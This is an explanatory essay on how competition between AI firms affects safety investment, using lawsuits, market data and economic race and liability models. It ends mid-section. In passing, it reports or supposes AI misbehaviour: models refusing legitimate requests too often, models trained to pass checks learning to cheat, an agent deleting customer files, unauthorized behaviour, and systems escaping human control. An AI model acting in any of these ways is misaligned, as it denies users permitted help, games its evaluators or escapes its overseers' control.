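# When competition between AI firms improves safety and when it erodes it

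## What it means for firms to compete on safety

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and investors. Before every release, they also decide how much to invest in safety. A firm makes a *safety investment* when it spends money or staff time, or delays a release, to make harm from its product less likely. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether competition increases or decreases this investment.

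In some markets, competition can favor safety. A carmaker whose new sedan wins a top award in an independent crash test advertises the award, which gives competitors with worse scores a reason to build stronger cars. Families suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allege that competition had the opposite effect there. They say that its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned Google planned to present its Gemini model on May 14, 2024, and ordered OpenAI to launch its new model, GPT-4o, on May 13. This cut months of planned safety testing to one week, they say, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesman conceded the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company cut corners.

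A similar story circulated in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had topped the industry's leaderboards and Altman had declared a "code red". Sun (2025) relayed a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved up the release of its GPT-5.2 model from later in the month to December 9. The model came out on December 11. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red.

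But the same companies also delay models over safety concerns. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, because of concerns about unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI had its customers or the government in mind. On November 30, Anthropic delayed its own next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

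### Who competes, and for what

*Model providers* train AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is growing fast. *Downstream firms* build products on a provider's model, such as a coding assistant or an image generator, so they buy in one market and sell in another. *Open-weight developers* publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes these developers as one source of pressure on the leading providers, because open-weight models can be cheaper to run and some buyers consider them safer.

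The payments company Stripe tracks nearly 20,000 businesses whose core product depends on AI, which gives a rough picture of the downstream market. In *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, Tedeschi (2026) found that their combined revenue rose 103% in the year to November 8, 2026. The typical business grew by 41%, so the larger ones are growing faster.

OpenAI still leads among consumers. In *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, 林 (2026) reported October figures from the web-analytics company Similarweb: ChatGPT drew 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites, Gemini 24.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%, up from 2.3% a year earlier. These figures exclude phone apps, so they miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and the Gemini app followed about ten weeks later.

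Business customers favor a different firm, Anthropic. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that among US clients of Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Some clients pay more than one provider. The data miss free tools such as Gemini and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), so they are a poor guide to how many businesses use Google's AI.

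Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this market, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. So only a few buyers have much power to reward a safer product, and they are probably better than most at judging safety. The average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure usage, also fell 21% in a month. Unless costs fall as fast, providers will have less money for anything customers do not ask for.

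Providers also compete for researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief. Safety concerns can also lead researchers to leave. Mills writes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 over such concerns.

AI firms also compete for investors. More than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Mills cites, and OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. The first to do so stands to gain an edge in securing chips, data centers and talent, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October.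 In it, the company tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it is legally required to balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. It is unclear how much that duty would cost shareholders. After closely reading the parts of the prospectus he thought relevant, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

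### Who suffers the harm

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by cause: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and the loss of human control over a system. For a question about competition, it is more useful to sort risks by who is harmed, because a firm's commercial reasons to prevent a harm depend on whether the person harmed is also the paying customer.

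Some harm falls on the user, as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or leaks a company's files. The gravest allegations concern mental health. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 blame ChatGPT for suicides and psychological injuries, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier ties her daughter's death by suicide in July 2025 to the hurried launch of GPT-4o. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their accusations resemble those that states had just settled with Meta. Users and their families are in a comparatively strong position because they know who supplied the product, can stop using it, and can sue.

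Misuse harms people other than the user. A fraudster who writes convincing emails with an AI model is satisfied with the product, and the victims may never have used it. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack can't respond by cancelling a subscription, because it has none. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made this assessment under its *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it applies before release. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and add that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

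Large-scale harm from a system that escapes human control could reach everyone, including the customers, employees and shareholders of firms that had nothing to do with it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic also says there that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident. No firm can expect to compensate the victims of an accident on that scale, and in the worst case no customers would survive to switch to a competitor.

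The word "safety" covers all of these harms, which makes claims about competition hard to interpret. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked companies why they had changed AI models. "Security and safety considerations" came first, with 46%, just ahead of price and performance (quoted in Willison, 2024). A bank afraid of leaking its clients' data would give that answer, and so would a laboratory worried about biological weapons, though such laboratories are surely rarer among buyers of office software.

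Measures that protect outsiders can even make a product worse for customers. In September 2026, after customers had complained that its models refused legitimate requests too often, Anthropic released new versions with looser safeguards. It promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. In the same week, OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports both announcements. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens protects outsiders but makes the model less useful to a biologist who pays for it. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less protection, though, because a more accurate filter also produces fewer false alarms. Monitoring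 raises the same difficulty. Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their data so that it could watch for misuse, which helped protect outsiders but which customers saw as a risk to themselves. It then introduced a system that doesn't require the storage.

### What buyers can see and what firms have to pay

Economists distinguish goods by when a customer can judge them. A shopper sees the color of a shirt before buying it, and a diner finds out whether a restaurant cooks well by eating there. A driver whose mechanic recommends new brake fluid may never learn whether the old fluid needed replacing. Economists call the mechanic's service a *credence good*, a product with a quality that the buyer cannot judge even after using it. An AI model has features of all three kinds. Anyone can compare prices in advance, and a programmer soon notices bad code, but no customer learns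 from daily use whether the model would help a stranger break into a power station.

*Observability* is how well a buyer can tell, before or after buying, how safe a product is. A buyer who opens a carton of eggs can check for cracks but not for salmonella. Outside inspection of products such as eggs and cars can reveal some of the risks that buyers can't detect themselves.

Even a fully informed buyer may not care about harm to others. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who neither make nor buy the product, such as smoke from a wood stove that drifts into a neighbor's home. The harm from fraud and cyberattacks committed with AI is an externality, as is most of the damage an uncontrolled system would do.

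Courts can make a firm pay for part of the harm from an accident it causes, and that part is the firm's *liability share*. For example, a moving company that drops a $2,000 piano and owes the owner $500 under its contract has a liability share of one quarter. Mills reports that people who are optimistic about AI safety, including President Trump, point to the prospect of civil or criminal liability. A firm may also worry about its reputation. Its *reputational incentive* is the future profit it would lose if it became known for unsafe products. A village baker who makes regular customers ill loses years of their business, whatever a court decides.

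The risk of losing customers can make safety testing profitable for a firm when liability alone does not. Suppose that an extra round of testing costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm by one percentage point. The testing prevents $10 million of expected harm, so society should want it. If the firm expects to pay 5% of the harm in damages, the testing saves it only $500,000 on average, and a firm that considers only profit will skip it. Now suppose that the accident would also destroy $200 million of the firm's future profit. That adds $2 million to the expected saving, and the testing pays for itself. But the firm will lose that profit only if customers hear of the accident, know which firm caused it and can switch to a competitor.

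Testing also delays release, and how much a firm loses from the delay depends on the *first-mover advantage*, the extra market share that a firm keeps because it released before its rival. For example, the first gym in a small town signs people up for a year and keeps some of them after a better gym opens. The size of this advantage in AI is uncertain, and the chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023 are an obvious source of evidence.

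Competition works mainly through the *marginal buyer*, a customer so close to indifferent between two sellers that a small change in quality can change their choice. For example, someone who lives midway between two similar supermarkets will switch for a shorter checkout line. AI providers will work to reduce refusals if their marginal buyers are engineers who lose patience with them, and to improve privacy if those buyers are hospital lawyers.

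When firms respond to each other as well as to buyers, their choices can reinforce each other. In a *race to the bottom*, each firm lowers its safety investment because its rivals do or might. For example, two pizza chains promise ever faster delivery, and their drivers speed. In a *race to the top*, each firm raises its investment because its rivals do or might. Restaurants on the same street that display hygiene grades in their windows, for instance, clean their kitchens to avoid having the worst grade. Both definitions include the motive, so two AI companies that delay their models because of government pressure are being careful but are not in a race to the top.

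People hold three views on how competition between AI firms affects safety. Some think it improves safety, because customers, staff and investors prefer careful firms and competitors then copy them. Others think it erodes safety, because the fastest firm wins the market and outsiders bear much of the harm. A third group thinks the effect depends on what buyers can see, how much of the harm a firm pays for and how much a head start is worth. The three groups disagree about whether customers reward safety they can see and punish AI firms for unsafe products, whether firms keep promises that buyers cannot check, and whether being first matters more than being careful. They also disagree about whether tests of AI measure safety at all, and whether rivals copy each other's safeguards or copy shortcuts that put outsiders at risk.

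## The case that rivalry rewards safety

Anthropic is the best-known supporter of the view that competition can make AI safer, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, initially worried that it would do the opposite. While at OpenAI, he helped discover that AI systems perform better when trained with more data and computing power. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that he grew concerned that these factors, combined with market incentives, could undermine safety. He left and co-founded Anthropic, which has since tried to make the same incentives favor safety.

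### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's web page *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as one of the company's seven values. The company says it wants a market in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". It calls safety the industry's collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

Dario Amodei has described how one careful company could influence the rest. It has to stay competitive, or its rivals can ignore it. If it shows that a developer can take precautions without falling behind, the others have reasons to do the same. Regulators may come to expect those precautions, researchers may prefer to work for the careful company, and customers sometimes prefer it too.

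Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, puts more weight on customers. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said at a public interview in December 2025, according to WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Anthropic publishes its models' limits and the tricks that get around their safeguards, and she compared this to a carmaker releasing footage of its crash tests. The footage may look alarming, but buyers may be more willing to buy the car if they learn that the carmaker used the tests to improve it. She argued that businesses that rely on a model for daily work because it invents fewer facts and produces less harmful content have no reason to switch to one that scores worse, so she thinks Anthropic's products set something close to a minimum standard for the whole market.

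Her examples are mostly faults that harm the paying customer. A bank would prefer the model that invents fewer figures even if its managers cared only about the bank. Her argument is therefore convincing for reliability but weaker for safeguards against misuse, which can annoy the customers who pay for them.

She also said that Anthropic's mission helps it keep its staff, which had grown from 200 to more than 2,000 people in a few years. Fast-growing revenue would attract staff too, so this growth in staff alone is weak evidence of how much researchers value safety.

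Dario Amodei said in a February 2026 interview that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder (Fortune, 2026). If customers fully rewarded that work right away, it would relieve the pressure. It could still help the company commercially later if a good reputation takes years to build.

### Zuckerberg's case against coordination

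In September 2026, Amodei called on companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and argued in a post on X on September 15 that every developer already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace (Zuckerberg, 2026).

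He gave two main reasons. First, people won't want *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, if the agents are "misaligned with them" and don't do what they ask. He expects trust and alignment to become what most distinguishes one company's agents from another's, and wrote that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." Second, developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. As evidence that a company can act on these incentives alone, he wrote that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security. He also said Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas because they helped it produce better work.

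About ten days later, Zuckerberg told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, holds a similar view. In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Huang advises companies to pause if they find that a product is unsafe, and otherwise to "run as fast as they can".

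Zuckerberg's position, unlike Anthropic's strategy, doesn't depend on a careful company near the front of the industry to put pressure on the others. In his view, customers and courts put pressure on each company directly.

The Muse delay partly supports Zuckerberg's argument. Meta gave up months of sales in a fast-moving market, and ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) noted that he contrasted the delay with rivals' calls for everyone to slow down together. But outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was for safety, or what Meta would have done if a competitor had been about to take its customers.

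His other statements strengthen that doubt. In August he had warned that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). A voluntary delay of a month would give foreign developers the same opening, so if he is right, an American company has a strong reason to skip the delay, whatever its customers think of safety.

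Liability can be expensive for a company and can change its product. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the potential harms of its social media platforms to children and teenagers. The Express Tribune reports that the agreement would also require a daily limit on teenagers' use. But the settlement came many years after the platforms had become popular with teenagers, and a company that expects to pay so late may not be very careful at the start.

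### How a reputation can keep quality high

Both versions of the argument rely on a company's fear of losing customers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when that fear is strong enough to keep a seller honest. They considered a seller whose customers can't judge quality before they buy and can't rely on a court to enforce the seller's promises. The seller can make more money today by secretly delivering a worse product that costs less to make, but customers then find out and nobody buys from that seller again.

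Let P be the price, H the cost of a high-quality product, L the cost of a low-quality one, and r the yearly interest rate. An honest seller earns P − H every year, and the future stream of that profit is worth (P − H)/r today. A seller who cheats saves H − L once and then loses the stream. Honesty pays if

(P − H)/r > H − L.

Suppose an AI company charges each customer $100 a year. Serving the customer costs $90 with thorough safety testing and $60 without it, so skipping the tests would save $30 this year. If the company keeps testing, it earns $10 a year from the customer, and at an interest rate of 10% those future profits are worth $100 today. The company would be foolish to risk losing that $100 to save $30, so it keeps testing.

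Now suppose a price war pushes the price down to $92. The company earns only $2 a year from honest business, so its future profits are worth $20 and it gains by cheating. In this example, the price has to stay above $93 for the promise of testing to be credible.

Competition therefore helps by giving customers a rival to switch to, without which the company has nothing to fear. But it hurts if it drives the price close to cost, because the company then has little left to lose. Klein and Leffler thought markets could solve this problem. Buyers who understand the seller's incentives will distrust a price that is too low, so firms compete for them by spending on things that would become worthless if the firm lost its reputation, such as an expensive shop sign or an advertising campaign. The extra profit per sale pays for that spending, and the seller still has a reason to be honest.

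This solution would be hard for AI's customers to apply. They would have to know roughly what careful testing costs and distrust a provider whose prices are too low to cover it.

Customers also have to hear about the cheating. If there is only a one in five chance that they do, the company in the first example can save $30 by skipping the tests at an expected loss of $20, so it will skip them. Rivals have a motive to spread bad news about each other, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei advised against it at a conference in September 2026. He said that attacking a competitor after an accident was tempting, but that it was more responsible for companies to examine their own records. Following his advice may well help engineers learn from accidents, but it would also make it harder for customers to learn which companies to avoid.

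### What competition adds in Tsoy's model

Klein and Leffler explain why a firm might keep its promises, but not how much it would spend on safety if its rivals were spending too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) addresses that question with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing downstream firms. In one example, the downstream firms are travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots use the provider's model. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

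The model has four steps. First, the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each of the m firms then negotiates a fee with the provider. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, for example with records of its customers' questions. Finally, the firms decide how much to sell. The provider and the firms all try to maximize profit, anticipating what the others will do in later steps.

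Each sale costs a firm

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the number of training examples that the firm adds, and n measures the provider's safety training. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The constant a covers ordinary costs and the accidents that training cannot prevent. The constant b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the effective training halves the avoidable costs.

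Training also costs money. Let λ be the price of one more example, and let A be the amount of profit a firm loses when its cost per sale goes up by one unit. The firm keeps adding examples until the next one costs as much as it saves, so that

βbA/(k + n^ρ)^(β+1) = λ.

Solving this for the total amount of effective training, k + n^ρ, gives Tsoy's formula:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the provider's contribution is smaller than k_m, each firm makes up the difference. If it is larger, the firms add nothing.

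Competition enters the formula through A. Tsoy measures how similar the firms' products are by their *substitutability*, γ, which is close to 0 for products that hardly compete and close to 1 for products that are nearly the same. For two rivals, A is 4Mq/((2 − γ)(2 + γ)), where M is the size of the market and q is the amount each firm sells per consumer. If the two firms agreed on the investments that maximized their combined profit, A would be 2Mq/(2 + γ). The rivals' A is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − γ). With β equal to 1, k_m depends on the square root of A, so rivals invest about 15% more than coordinating firms if substitutability is 0.5, and about 35% more if it is 0.9.

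Competing firms invest more in safety than firms that coordinate because each wants the other's customers. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly at its rival's expense. A competing firm counts all the extra sales as a gain, while firms that coordinate also count the rival's loss, so the investment looks less worthwhile to them.

However, competition also reduces each firm's sales and profit, and with fewer sales, a firm saves less by making each one safer. The table compares these effects for two firms with β equal to 1. It sets the training of firms whose products don't compete at 1,000 examples and assumes that the provider contributes less than the firms want in total. The last column gives the amount that would maximize the sum of the firms' profits and the consumers' benefit from the product.

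| Substitutability | Rivals | Coordinating firms | Best for firms and consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,225 |
| 0.5 | 924 | 800 | 1,058 |
| 0.9 | 930 | 690 | 963 |

The rivals invest more than coordinating firms but 7% to 8% less than firms that don't compete at all. They also invest less than the amount in the last column, which leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. With five firms and a substitutability of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas give 764 examples for each rival and 500 for each coordinating firm. The gap between rivals and coordinating firms is wider with five firms than with two, but each of the five rivals is less safe than either rival in the two-firm case.

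So Tsoy's result supports the view that competition rewards safety only if the alternative is firms coordinating to make money. It doesn't count against Amodei's proposal, since he wants companies to coordinate to be more careful.

### Why the provider may do too little

In the main version of the model, the provider doesn't pay for accidents. It does safety training because firms will pay a higher fee for safer AI. But it has to pay for the training before it negotiates the fee, so each firm can then bargain for part of the benefit. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the firms pay a fixed subscription, the provider pays the whole cost of extra training and gets half of the gain.

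With equal bargaining power, a subscription and ρ equal to one half, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's profit, as long as the firms also do their own training. All the firms would be better off if they paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately, and none wants to pay for training that also helps its competitors.

When a provider does less safety training, downstream firms that still add their own training examples make up the difference, and the industry pays more than necessary for the same level of safety. The final product becomes less safe when downstream firms rely on the provider for all of their safety training. Some improvements can come only from providers, since most downstream firms can't retrain a large model from scratch.

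Competition between providers, which is what Anthropic and Zuckerberg have in mind, does little to improve safety in Tsoy's model. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers in which switching is costly. A firm that can turn to another provider can negotiate a lower fee, but the amount of safety training stays the same. The sketch leaves out much that matters in practice, such as a provider's own reputation. Still, it means that the model's main result applies to the travel agencies, and that applying it to OpenAI and Anthropic requires a further argument.

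Tsoy also considers what happens if the provider is liable for accidents. If a government merely moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's safety investment changes. Additional liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall. Zuckerberg's argument from liability therefore depends on whether the law adds to total liability and on how many accidents training can prevent.

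### Catastrophes, outsiders and careless firms

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks by assumption. It covers frequent, smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that predictably become rarer as training increases. Nobody has comparable data on how a loss of human control becomes less likely. Klein and Leffler's mechanism has a similar limit, since it works only if customers survive an accident.

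Some people reply that the same training prevents small and large failures. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, has reportedly cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from around 70% to under 5%. *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes his reasoning. He thinks models turn out well if developers train them on written principles of good conduct, and badly if developers rely heavily on rewarding them for passing automatic checks. A model trained mainly to pass checks may learn to cheat, which customers dislike, so he expects the market to push developers toward training on written principles.

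Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who examined Anthropic's prospectus, disagreed on the same podcast. He places much of his hope in training on written principles, but pointed out that Anthropic already does this and its model, Claude, has still behaved badly. He also doubted that every developer would adopt a better method just because it existed. Finally, a 95% chance that alignment succeeds leaves at least a 5% chance of disaster, and other dangers could raise the total risk.

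Davidad's argument works best for faults that show up in everyday use. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and the developer has a reason to find the cause. But if a model behaves badly only in a rare situation, customers have nothing to complain about until that situation arises, and the market would meanwhile reward the developer for the good behavior they had seen.

Zuckerberg's argument faces a different problem when AI harms people other than the customer. Meta's manifesto defines alignment as making sure that agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's". Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* asks what happens if that person values bullying or wants help to oppress a community. Zuckerberg can answer that liability covers such cases, but then the pressure on firms comes from lawsuits instead of customers, and his argument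 depends on whether victims can identify the developer and win in court.

Even where customers do care, pressure on the industry doesn't guarantee that every company will respond. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this objection in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, an April 2025 post in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. He accepted that competition brings some improvements. When customers complain that a model is unreliable, its developer hurries to fix it, and a rival with the same fault has to catch up. But Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and if a technology is dangerous enough, one careless developer can cause a disaster while the rest are still improving. Adler concluded that governments should also set a minimum standard.

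Supporters of the race to the top can accept most of this. Adler noted that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had never claimed that competition would be enough, and Amodei's later call for a coordinated slowdown suggests that he doesn't think it would be. Tsoy's results give some support to combining competition with a minimum standard. In the model, a standard below the level that firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a stricter one makes them invest more. But if it is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Adler's objection is harder to reconcile with the position of Zuckerberg, who expects each company to decide for itself when its models are safe enough.

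## The case that rivalry erodes safety

Zuckerberg's position assumes that a company free to set its own pace will take as long as safety requires. The main case against it is that competition can push even executives who are neither greedy nor careless to release sooner than they would like. A company whose managers would like another three months of testing may still release now, because a rival could use those months to take its customers. If the rival's managers reason the same way, both release early and neither gains an advantage.

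Economists and AI researchers have modeled this argument mathematically. Rivalry can make firms less careful in all of these models, but results differ on whether a race becomes more dangerous when there are more rivals or when rivals know more about each other.

### Precautions as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models respond to it. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and another team's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as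 bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

es/μ = 1/n, so that s = μ/(en).

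"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which teams can gain speed by skipping precautions. If teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, they take every precaution when μ/(en) is at least 1, where μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 out of 1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. A team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by skipping precautions. Teams are safer when there is less enmity between them. If e falls to 0.5, the two teams take every precaution.

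A larger μ also makes the race safer, because differences in capability then decide the winner and a team gains little by skimping on safety. But the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then needs only to stay ahead of the team in second place, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) takes 30% of the possible precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

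| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Teams that don't know how strong they are or how close their rivals are all behave like an average team.

Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

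The result about information also depends on the model's unusual assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, included luck, so that a small lead raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads nearly always decide the race. Otherwise, public knowledge is often safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart stop cutting corners, and this outweighs the harm from rivals who learn that they are close.

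Small leads do not seem decisive in the chatbot market, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have many users. They could matter much more in a race to build an AI that speeds up its own development, because a small lead might grow quickly.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk rises if the losers' systems are dangerous too, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each team can leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the others. This version seems closer to the AI industry, where the company in third place still sells its model.

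### Releasing before the tests are finished

The teams in these models choose once how careful to be, and they have no customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a situation closer to a product launch. Two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe, and each decides whether to release it now or delay release to test it. The model uses six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
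|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a firm's product is unsafe | 0.25 |
| L | What an accident costs a firm that has the whole market | 4 |
| β | Chance that testing exposes an unsafe product | 1 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two products' risks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| k | Market share that a firm keeps after a head start, if its product is safe | 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9 |
| δ | Weight of later profits compared with profits now | 1 |

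A firm that sells a safe product without competition earns 1 per period, and two firms that enter together split the market and any liability equally. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period it is released, and the firm then withdraws it. A safe product always passes the test, but an unsafe one fails only with probability β. For example, if the chance that a product is unsafe before testing, λ, is 25% and β is 0.8, a pass lowers that chance to about 6%.

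In this example, 1 stands for $100 million. A firm that releases without testing has a 75% chance of earning $100 million in the first period and a 25% chance of losing $400 million, so it loses $25 million on average. Testing is perfect, and its only drawback is delay. If the firms wanted to maximize their combined profit, both would wait.

With these numbers, there is a 65.6% chance that both products are safe, and each firm has a 9.4% chance of being the only one with a safe product. If both firms wait, each can expect 65.6% of $50 million plus 9.4% of $100 million, or $42.2 million. If both release early, neither gains a head start. They split the first-period loss of $25 million and then earn the same as before, so each can expect $29.7 million, $12.5 million less than if both had waited.

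What a firm earns by moving differently from its rival depends on k. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Share kept after a head start | Releases early while the rival waits | Waits while the rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23.8 | 35.6 |
| 80% | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 43.4 | 15.9 |

At 60%, a firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, waiting brings $42.2 million and releasing early brings $23.8 million. If the rival releases early, waiting brings $35.6 million and releasing early too brings $29.7 million.

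At 80%, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to wait, it earns more by waiting too ($42.2 million instead of $36.9 million). But if it expects the rival to release early, it earns more by doing the same ($29.7 million instead of $22.5 million). Choi and colleagues attribute premature release in such cases to fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off if both waited, and they would wait if each could trust the other's promise to do so.

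At 90%, such a promise would fail. Even a firm certain that its rival would wait could earn $43.4 million by releasing early, slightly more than the $42.2 million it would earn by keeping its word, so both release early. In this example, fear that the rival will release early can cause premature release once the share is above about 69%. Above about 88%, a firm releases early whatever it expects its rival to do.

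Liability doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Choi and colleagues worked out how much a firm without rivals should have to pay for an accident so that it releases its product when society would want it to. If D is the total harm and C is the benefit of a safe product to consumers, measured against the firm's profit, the right amount is

L = D/(1 + C).

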